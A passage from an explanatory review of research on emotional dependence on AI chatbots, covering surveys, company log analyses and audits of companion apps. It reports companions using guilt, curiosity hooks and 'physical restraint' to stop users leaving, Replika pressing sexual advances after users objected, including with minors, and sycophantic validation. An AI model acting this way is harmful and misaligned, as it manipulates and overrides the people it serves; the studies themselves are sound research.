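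When surveys are months apart, the model can also miss an effect that appears within a week and fades. Imprecise answers can bias its estimates too. If Ben was already lonelier in January than his score suggested, the model starts from too low a figure, and its estimate of the chatbot's effect may include loneliness he already had.

The panel's results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

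In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but finds it more surprising that this may leave them lonelier. The second finding has weaker support because it appeared on only one of the two measures, a single question. Answers to a single question shift with passing moods, while the broader measure is more stable and so leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. People might feel more isolated because of chatbots without losing any friends, or the result on that one question might be a fluke.

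The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The Star reported that the answer to whether chatbots reduce loneliness was "a pretty clear no", a stronger conclusion than the panel data can support.

### A year later on Character.AI

Zhang's team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. Their main conclusion, that greater engagement goes with less in-person contact and so with lower well-being, is much weaker than it sounds.

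How people reported using the chatbots in the first survey had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and use at the time of the second survey (−0.03 for intensity of use). This later use was linked to well-being, but the researchers measured both in the same survey.

The evidence on human contact has the same problem. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an effect of only about −0.02 that would pass through human contact. The first survey hadn't asked about in-person contact, so a woman who has always spent her evenings alone would look the same in the data as one who gave up her friends for a chatbot. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues,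 people who gave up AI saw others in person more often, which is better evidence that AI displaces human contact.

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. In the first survey, people who later returned had reported less intensive chatbot use and lower well-being than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but much of the drop may reflect who came back. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but couldn't correct for others.

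The study gives better evidence on how use changes over time. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Heavier users were more likely to have continued, but those who had come mainly for company were no more likely to continue than anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting companionship is enough to make people unable to stop, though it doesn't show whether those who continued could have stopped.

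Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used them intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had initially wanted company. This fits Joan's story, in which a bond grows out of use that began for other reasons, although Character.AI invited role-play and romance from the first day and her email assistant did not.

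### What the questionnaires measure

All these correlations depend on questionnaires, and researchers have not agreed on what the questionnaires should measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use and compares what researchers set out to study with the questions they asked.

One questionnaire mixed statements about finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend and always preferring it for finding information. Suppose three people rate these statements from 1 to 5, and each gives a 5 to a different statement and a 1 to the other two. All three score 7, although the one who can't stop may need help, the one who regards ChatGPT as a friend may be attached to it, and the third finds it handier than a search engine.

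The mismatch was worst for emotional dependence. Of six studies meant to examine it, four used questions about addictive behaviour, one used a mixture, and only one used questions mainly about emotional dependence. Another study used the label "functional dependence" for questions that largely measured whether people trusted the chatbot's answers.

Many of the survey questions come from research on other habits. Researchers adapted scales for smartphones, social media and computers, and one team borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Chen, Wang and colleagues built a dependence scale for Chinese college students from interviews and theories of problematic internet use.

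Borrowing an existing scale saves work, but Dagnino and colleagues object that researchers should test whether problems with chatbots have the same structure as problems with games or gambling, rather than assume it. People writing a smartphone scale have no reason to ask whether users feel guilty about leaving the phone alone for the night, but guilt about leaving a companion chatbot alone might be the main reason someone keeps using it.

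Overlapping questions can also produce high correlations. Heng and Zhang found a correlation of 0.799 between emotional attachment to a chatbot and problematic use, which is exceptionally high for two separate psychological traits. Attachment may nearly always come with loss of control, or the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing, such as how much chatbots matter to a person.

In another review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) proposes distinguishing between what people want from a chatbot and how well they control their use of it. A person may want help with tasks or want closeness, and either kind of use may or may not be under control. Yan worked alone and did not keep full records of the search, so the review may have missed relevant studies. Yan judged that none of the 22 empirical studies examined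 for links and outcomes could support a firm claim about causes.

### People who call themselves dependent

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them. The 74 who said they did still mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots, both they and the other participants typically chose the strongest possible disagreement.

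The participants may have meant something else by dependence. They described using chatbots constantly, to save time and to do thinking they would once have done themselves, and they worried that their skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship. But some of what they described resembles entanglement. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision, and had to talk to one to feel better when anxious. Like Joan, that person might get a low score on a scale designed around craving and lost sleep.

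People who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while other users typically did so several times a week, but the two groups' sessions did not differ significantly in length. A rule that interrupts people after a long session would therefore miss someone who asks for two minutes of reassurance 20 times a day.

The researchers also asked how 15 chatbot features affected people's use. The groups differed on only one, the way the chatbot validates or supports the user's thoughts and feelings. Those who felt dependent typically said this somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had little effect. This fits the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which agreement alone made a chatbot more attractive as an adviser.

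The other 14 features may still be harmful. The researchers counted only differences of more than 0.7 of a standard deviation, which excludes moderate ones. People also don't always know what influences them. Someone may notice that a chatbot takes her side but not that its tone keeps her using it.

### Who appears most vulnerable

The most consistent survey finding is that people who feel poorly connected to others turn to chatbots for company more often. Folk and Dunn found that feeling less connected came before an increase in use. But greater use is not the same as dependence, and the direct link between loneliness and dependence is weak.

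People with attachment anxiety and people who readily see a chatbot as human may be at greater risk of dependence. The evidence comes mainly from single surveys in China, and one of the two estimates for attachment anxiety is more than twice the other. Among Character.AI users who mainly wanted company, those readier to confide in the chatbots had lower well-being, though the low well-being may well have come first.

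Young age is harder to judge as a risk factor. Dagnino and colleagues list younger age and male gender as risk factors for addiction-like use, but more than half of the studies they reviewed recruited college or university students, and such samples contain few older people for comparison.

None of this would make it easy to pick out the users who need protection. If loneliness and dependence both follow a bell curve and have the correlation of 0.194 that Liu, Shih and colleagues found, about 15% of the loneliest fifth of users would be among the most dependent tenth, compared with 10% of users overall. A company that offered safeguards only to the loneliest fifth of its users would miss about 70% of the most dependent tenth.

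## What usage data and chat logs show

A chatbot company can look for its most dependent users in its chat logs instead of surveying people about loneliness. The logs record what people told a chatbot, which may differ from what they remember or admit in a survey, and they cover millions of people who would never join a study. But researchers have to define what counts as dependence in a transcript, and when there are millions of transcripts, they have to use a language model to review most of them.

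### A few heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues without any human reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt with one question about a conversation for a language model to answer. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. When one of these was positive, narrower classifiers checked for particular behaviour, such as the user expressing affection or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

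The researchers focused on voice chat because they expected live speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered the one for pet names more than twice as often.

Even so, among about 6,000 power users who chatted mainly in English, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The whole group consisted of exceptionally heavy users, so that tenth is a tiny fraction of all ChatGPT users.

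Heavy use is a poor indicator of emotional use. A driver who has ChatGPT quiz him on history for three hours a day could be a heavy user without ever telling it how he feels.

The researchers also followed power users over time, fitting a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Most of the lines were flat or falling, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually draws people in deeper. But people entered the group on an unusually busy day, so some of the falling lines may reflect a return to normal. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a rising line reflected the chatbot's behaviour or an event in the person's life, such as a divorce.

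In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But these people had chosen whether to speak or type. In the MIT trial, researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice, and the text chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often than those of either voice chatbot. People probably choose voice when they already want to talk about something personal, so the gap in ordinary use is weak evidence about how a human-like voice affects them.

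### Counting a rare condition

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* cites a count from that month of more than 800 million weekly users. For 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week.

The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how often these people express attachment. About a fifth of their messages show it if they send as many as the average user (0.03 ÷ 0.15), or about 2% if they send ten times as many.

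The 1.2 million is less solid than it looks, because even a very accurate classifier can badly miscount something rare. Suppose that only 400,000 people are really attached and that the classifier catches 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others:

| | People | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really attached | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Not attached | 799,600,000 | 799,600 |
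| Total | 800,000,000 | 1,159,600 |

The company would then report a rate of 0.145%, almost exactly the published figure, although the true rate was 0.05% and more than two-thirds of the people flagged were not attached. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the number of people flagged would drop to about 440,000. To tell those two error rates apart, someone would have to check by hand whether the classifier had wrongly flagged ten or one of around 10,000 ordinary users.

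These error rates are invented, and the real count could instead be too low. If 2.4 million people were attached, a classifier that never flagged anyone wrongly but missed half of the attached users would count only 1.2 million. It would also miss anyone who is attached to ChatGPT but never says so.

OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and reports the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The company gives a model conversations in which a user seems to be relying on it too heavily, then grades the replies. The scores measure whether the model answers as OpenAI wants, but not how many users are dependent or whether the approved answers make them less so.

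### Looking for enmeshment

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring entanglement. It used a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations irrelevant to the study, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

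Three of the scales covered ways in which a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The other four covered conditions that might make such distortion more likely:

| Scale | What counts as severe | Conversations rated moderate or severe | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Treating the AI as a master, parent or divine guide | 539 | 0.04% |
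| Attachment | An identity enmeshed with the AI | 4,150 | 0.28% |
| Reliance and dependency | Being unable to function without the AI | 3,850 | 0.26% |
| Vulnerability | Acute crisis or danger | 31,222 | 2.08% |

The criteria for severe attachment include being unable to tell one's own thoughts or voice from the AI's and depending on its replies for all of one's self-worth. To guide the model, the researchers wrote an example of a user who sits down to write in a journal and realises the entry is addressed to the chatbot. When this user tries to work out what they want, they hear the chatbot's voice and can't find their own.

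Severe attachment is broader than entanglement in one respect, because people can be rated as severely attached without any confusion about whose thoughts are whose. For example, someone might be in love with Claude, or spend hours saving a persona's memories so that it will continue in the next chat.

It is narrower in another respect, because the scale covers only relationships in which the user treats the AI as a peer. Users who trust Claude's judgement above their own belong under authority projection, and those who can't make small decisions without it, such as what to have for lunch, belong under reliance. Joan feels uneasy about decisions she hasn't discussed, which fits the description of mild reliance, so she would not be included in the counts in the table.

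Severe attachment appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations, and moderate or severe attachment in about one in 360. These are shares of conversations, not of people, so a user who expressed attachment every night that week could have contributed several.

Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The great majority were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created. A strong bond evidently doesn't require a companion app or an invented persona. But Claude has its own name and manner, so this doesn't show that people would bond as readily with a chatbot that had neither.

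In one group of conversations, users described the AI as their only or main emotional outlet. About half of these users called this a problem but carried on.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and in 0.018% of conversations they found evidence that users had acted against their own values under the chatbot's influence. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately, and come back to say things like "it wasn't me". They could still tell their own voice from the chatbot's, but only after sending the message. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

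Opus 4.5's ratings exactly matched a person's on 74% of 50 test conversations and came within one level on 96%, which is good enough to describe common patterns. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, and 50 conversations are too few to reveal an error that happens once in 1,000. In a separate test, the screening model had thrown out about 12% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

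### A rise without a clear cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share rated moderate or severe rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, both for potential distortion and for the four conditions in the table taken together.

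A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rates also went up within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it.

The rise could also come from a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Fifty are emotional, and many of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model makes 400 of those complaints unnecessary, the emotional share rises from 5% to 8.3%, although the number of emotional conversations hasn't changed. People may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that entanglement is becoming more common.

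Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trained its chatbot simply to win approval could make the problem worse. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score replies during training and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much. Training with that model would therefore do little to reduce them.

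### Matching the user's mood

People may feel close to a chatbot partly because the emotional tone of its messages follows theirs. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about companion apps. They used one model to turn the images into text and another to score each message for emotions such as joy, sadness, anger and love. The emotions in the companions' messages closely mirrored those in the users' messages.

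A chatbot can mirror a user's emotions without being sycophantic. If Joan complains about her brother, it can sound as upset as she is without agreeing that he behaved badly. Between people, such responsiveness helps build trust and intimacy, and Chu and colleagues argue that a chatbot may set off the same process. It probably doesn't need much human-like design to do so, because a sad or tender reply is a likely continuation of a sad message for a language model. Removing the chatbot's name and picture might not affect the mirroring.

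Nor is it always comforting. Some of the exchanges resembled toxic relationships, with verbal abuse, emotional manipulation and self-harm.

The screenshots are good evidence that companions mirror emotion, but they don't show whether users whose companions mirrored them more became more attached. They contained about five messages on average, and people presumably posted them because they were funny, touching or disturbing. To test whether mirroring increases attachment, researchers would have to vary the mirroring while holding agreement constant, the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues did.

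Chu and colleagues also say the users tend to be young men who cope poorly with stress. They inferred this from the other forums that members of these communities used, without knowing anyone's age or sex, so the description applies to the communities and may not fit the people who posted the screenshots. Of the companion forums' links to other communities, 40.8% were to mental health forums and 24.5% to forums about human relationships, which suggests that many members were looking for support as well as romance.

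### Reliance, message by message

Nguyen and colleagues compiled 14 signs of overreliance from earlier studies, along with 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people then coded each of the 114 donated companion conversations for these, message by message.

The signs vary greatly in seriousness, and the mildest account for most of the total. Of the 72 conversations with at least one sign, 58 included a user treating the AI as a genuine companion and 35 included a user sharing details of their private life. Telling a companion that one's parents are fighting is enough for the second. Signs closer to entanglement were much rarer:

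- In 13 conversations, users gave the AI authority over important emotional judgements, such as whether they were overreacting.
- In three, they described the AI as part of who they were.
- In one, a user reported being unable to stop coming back.

As on ChatGPT, a few people accounted for much of the behaviour. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages with a sign of overreliance. This is partly because a few donors had talked to their companions far more than the rest, which gave them more chances to show a sign.

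The logs also contain a clear case of role-taking. One woman told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. She had earlier credited it with helping to keep her alive, so a relationship that had helped her also left her feeling obligated.

Nguyen and colleagues found that signs of overreliance often appeared together with harm, especially dependency and negative emotions. The link with dependency results partly from the method, which lists "emotional dependence" as a sign and "dependency" as a harm, so a single message can count as both. The link with negative emotions is more informative, but people also confide more when they are already unhappy.

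The researchers then tested whether language models could find the signs automatically, and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14. In these tests, one message in five contained the sign in question, but a sign can be much rarer in real conversations. Users claimed that the AI was uniquely able to meet their needs in only 16 of 12,726 real messages.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of such claims in the test and 90% of its flags are correct. It would then wrongly flag 2.5% of other messages. Run on all the real messages, it would find about 14 of the 16 claims and wrongly flag about 318 other messages. An app that interrupted users at every flag would be wrong about 22 times for each time it was right. A real detector might do better, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately confusing, but good test results don't mean an app could safely act on each flag.

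### What happens outside the chat

Some of the most important signs of entanglement don't appear in chat logs. A transcript can show that a man talks to his companion chatbot every evening, but not that he used to spend those evenings with a friend, unless he mentions it. It also can't show what his life would be like without the chatbot, such as whether he would phone the friend or sit alone.

Even repeated use can be hard to detect. Anthropic's researchers rated each conversation separately, so someone who started a new chat each time they wanted reassurance might seem fine in every one. The donated companion logs cover longer histories in principle, but half of those with usable dates spanned a couple of hours or less.

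People also use more than one app. If a woman discusses work with ChatGPT and her marriage with Replika, each company sees only part of her reliance on chatbots. If she then stops using ChatGPT, OpenAI can't tell whether she has gone back to talking with her friends or now discusses work with Replika too.

The companies decide who can study the data they have. OpenAI and Anthropic analysed their own users, with some outside researchers as co-authors, and published the questions they used to classify conversations. Others can apply those questions to different data, but they can't reproduce the original counts. Neither company's figures cover companion apps, where one would expect the strongest bonds. For Replika and Character.AI, outside researchers have had to rely on what users donate or post, and the users who do so may be unusual. Outside researchers aren't always fully independent either,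 since one of the senior researchers on Nguyen and colleagues' team sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

Users can help avoid part of this problem by sharing their records directly with researchers, as some did in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Combined with surveys and a break from AI, these records provide much of the information missing from a company's logs. But a sample of a few hundred people is too small to reveal much about a condition that may affect one user in 700.

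## Audits, user accounts and product changes: how boundaries fail

Researchers who can't see a companion app's logs can use the app themselves, collect what its users post online, and compare posts from before and after the company changes the product. These methods show how a boundary between user and chatbot fails better than a questionnaire does, because they capture what the chatbot wrote at the time.

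### Chatbots that seem to need care

Linnea Laestadius and colleagues read 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some people who depended on Replika emotionally felt that it had needs and feelings, and put those needs before their own. The researchers argued that this role-taking sets dependence on a companion chatbot apart from dependence on other technology.

Role-taking can lead someone who came to the app for comfort to start looking after the chatbot instead. For example, a man who downloads a companion because he feels low in the evenings might open it a few months later on an evening when he feels good, because he thinks it has missed him.

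Meeting a chatbot's stated needs sometimes costs the user money. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, paraphrase an exchange in which a user has changed Replika's outfit but doesn't have enough of the app's coins for a necklace. Replika asks for the necklace anyway, and the user promises to try. The app sells virtual outfits, and the researchers classify such requests as manipulation.

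A post doesn't always show how seriously the user means it. Someone who writes that her Replika gets lonely may be playing along with the fiction, and the evidence of role-taking is stronger when she gives up something for it, such as sleep or money. But in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers, some users felt guilty or obliged towards a companion they knew was artificial.

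*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) analyses four traits in detail, including high attachment anxiety in the companion and a tendency to make users protective of it. The paper suggests, as hypotheses for others to test, that companies may produce such traits by training companions towards the wrong objective and that the traits may reduce users' autonomy.

### Refusals that do not hold

A user can also set a limit in plain words and find that the chatbot ignores it. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, most of them screenshots, which 10,149 users had posted to a Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. They sorted the harmful replies into six categories:

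| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing a sexual advance after the user objects |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user's daughter has been bullied |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling the user that they are a failure |
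| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Presenting drug use as harmless fun |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Hinting that it has been watching the user |

The researchers also classified Replika's role in the harm by who started it and how directly Replika took part. Replika is a perpetrator if it insults a user unprompted and an instigator if it suggests that the user take drugs. When the user brings up drugs first, Replika is a facilitator if it joins in and an enabler if it merely approves. Different roles need different remedies. Sycophancy mostly makes a chatbot an enabler, so a less agreeable model might help there, but a chatbot that presses on after a user refuses has the opposite problem of deferring too little to the user.

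The most common form of harassment was sexual misconduct, with 1,678 excerpts. In one exchange, Replika described grabbing the user by the hair and kissing them. The user told it to stop, Replika asked whether it should, and the user had to say it again. Other users who thought of Replika only as a friend, some of them minors, reported that it kept flirting after they objected. The category also covers sexual conversations with minors and replies that make light of sexual misconduct, so not every excerpt involves a refusal.

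Refusals probably fail partly because a language model treats a user's refusal as one more line in the conversation. After 40 lines of a love scene, another line of the scene is still a plausible continuation. People normally understand that "stop" overrides everything before it, but a model has to learn this in training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues found harmful behaviour in 29.3% of the excerpts, but this is weak evidence of how often Replika behaved badly. The figure may also be too high for the excerpts themselves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified most of them, and it seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers did. In a random sample of 2,000 excerpts that the researchers coded by hand, they found harm in 454, or 22.7%.

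The larger problem is that users chose what to post. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, so only about one in 1,000 contributed an excerpt. If 1% of 10 million users received an unwanted advance and one in 100 of those people posted about it, the forum would contain 1,000 such posts. It would contain the same number if 10% received an advance and one in 1,000 of them posted. Someone reading the forum could not tell the two cases apart, although the problem is ten times as common in the second. The posts do establish that Replika ignored refusals, and they show what that looked like to the user.

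In posts attributed to teenagers, users described what *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* calls role drift, in which a companion shifts into romance or sex that the user doesn't want. The paper also cites earlier studies in which sexual conversations continued after users had disclosed that they were minors. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those that the language model had labelled as a teenager's were labelled correctly, but the researchers couldn't verify anyone's age.

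### Goodbyes that the chatbot contests

Researchers can avoid relying on what users choose to share by holding the conversations themselves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They held 200 conversations on each app, using GPT-4o to simulate the user. After exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion, GPT-4o sent a stock goodbye, such as a remark about logging off. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

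Five of the six apps produced manipulative replies, at rates of 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

Other accounts of the audit give different numbers. De Freitas later wrote of five platforms, all of which used the tactics, apparently leaving out Flourish. Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* has the right number of apps but reports a rate of 43%. The current version of the original paper gives 37.4%, the average for the five apps that used the tactics. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the team had expected a much lower number (*'I exist solely for you, remember?'*, 2025).

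The paper calls these "real farewells", but no human user was trying to leave. People also often close an app without saying goodbye. In separate data, the researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though the share rose above half in very long conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations on those apps would include a manipulative reply, with a higher share among people who talk for a long time.

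De Freitas and colleagues sorted the replies into six tactics and then tested five of them in experiments:

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, for comparison | – | 16 | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | 42 | 70 |
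| Pressing the user to answer a question | 19.8% | 55 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic, asking whether the user is leaving already, is also the mildest, and a friend who asks this is usually just being polite. The audit's result doesn't depend on this tactic, because after excluding every reply that used it, at least 246 of the 1,000 goodbyes on the five apps still met with a different one.

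Responsibility for the replies is less clear. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and users write many of these characters. A possessive boyfriend character who grabs the user's wrist may be following a description that another user wrote. Chai and Replika had lower rates than PolyBuzz and Talkie, but the apps differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics come from the companies' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from something nobody intended. The result for Flourish does show that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without these tactics.

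In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and were then told to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either good wishes or a manipulative message, usually one close to a message from the audit. People could then end the conversation or carry on for up to ten minutes. All five manipulative tactics kept them longer than the good wishes did. The most effective was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. People sent an average of 3.6 messages after it, about 16 times the 0.23 they sent after the good wishes, though the extra time came to only about 82 seconds.

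Curiosity explained much of the effect of Jessie's hint. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, often to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie asked one person whether it mattered to them at all, they assured Jessie that it had been more than enough.

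That reply resembles role-taking, but guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. Jessie's most direct appeal for care, that it existed solely for the user and needed them, kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. This is unsurprising, since participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas's caregiving theory predicts a stronger effect on long-term users, but no experiment has tested them.

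Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People evidently don't need to be attached to a chatbot to be curious about what it was going to say, so staying an extra minute is not a sign of dependence. These single conversations can't show what happens when a companion chatbot tries to keep someone from leaving at every goodbye for a year.

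The last column of the table comes from 1,137 people who read a short exchange on an imaginary app. Replies that sounded needy or violent hurt the company most. Replies hinting that something was being held back, which had kept people longest, made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral reply did. A company that watched only its usage figures and complaints would therefore have reason to keep using such replies.

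Companies can also discourage users from deleting their accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people who were doing so. It warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". Language models generate the characters' replies, but someone at the company presumably wrote or approved this message.

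### When the company changes the chatbot

A relationship with a chatbot can also end because the company changes the product. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed the erotic roleplay it had offered to paying adults. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, anger about unwanted advances led to the removal. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, attributes it to Italy's data protection authority, which had raised concerns about risks to minors. The change protected people whose refusals Replika had ignored, but it also took the roleplay away from adults who had welcomed it, some of whom experienced the removal as a romantic rejection. Luka restored the feature for selected users a month later.

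In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users were attached to, with GPT-5. The company had announced the change in advance. Users found the new model colder, and it was reportedly less sycophantic.

In "Mourning the loss of AI companions" (2026), De Freitas and his colleagues used both updates as natural experiments, which are events that researchers did not arrange but that change conditions for many people at once. A failing marriage may explain why one heavy user becomes miserable, but separate personal troubles would not explain a rise in distress among thousands of users in the week of a software update.

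The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted words and did not assess anyone clinically.

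These percentages are shares of posts, so they can rise because new people start posting, even if the regular posters feel the same as before. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in a month, 130 of them negative. If 400 unhappy users who had never posted before each add one complaint, the negative share rises from 13% to 38%. Those 400 people would be upset, but the increase would be little evidence of how the typical user felt. De Freitas told Boles that he expects people on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user.

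The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, as we would expect if people form closer bonds with a companion app than with an assistant. But Luka removed a sexual feature without warning, while OpenAI announced a new model with a different manner. The difference in reaction could be due to the suddenness of the change or the loss of that feature as much as to the type of product.

Angry posts could reflect grief or just the irritation of customers who have lost something they paid for, so the researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and rate how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. The users rated the same feelings for a pet and for a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. De Freitas reports that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than about losing the other things, but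 they expected to mourn it more than anything else except the pet.

This contrast is good evidence that users regard the loss as more than a consumer complaint. However, the users only imagined the loss, and people may misjudge how they would feel. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), specifies that its respondents were active users, so the sample would have missed anyone who had lost interest in Replika and left without distress.

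On both forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and to want the old version back. This fits the idea that attachment makes an update harder to bear. But the evidence for the attachment and the distress often came from the same post, and unhappy people may describe a bond in stronger terms after losing it.

OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o after complaints and tried to make GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, as Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) recount in *Digital Companionship*. This may have comforted users who missed the old model. But warmth also strengthened people's bonds with chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so responding to users' grief with a warmer chatbot may mean that more people grieve when it is next changed or withdrawn.

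When an app closes, users cannot ask for an earlier version back. Users of a companion called Soulmate learned of its closure in advance, and the communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 of them in the days before and after. Most described a complicated loss that resembled a death. Many used the notice to plan for the closure with their companion, and most coped by saving its personality so that they could recreate it on another platform.

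More endings of this kind are likely. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and other companies may follow as laws to protect vulnerable users take effect. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has designed for the end of a relationship. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, people generally found more closure when they ended the relationship themselves than when a platform abruptly changed it. The paper recommends that companies explain what is changing and whether it is permanent, and give users a chance to say goodbye. A farewell feature would need careful testing, given how companions in the audit responded to ordinary goodbyes.

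### Sliding in and getting out

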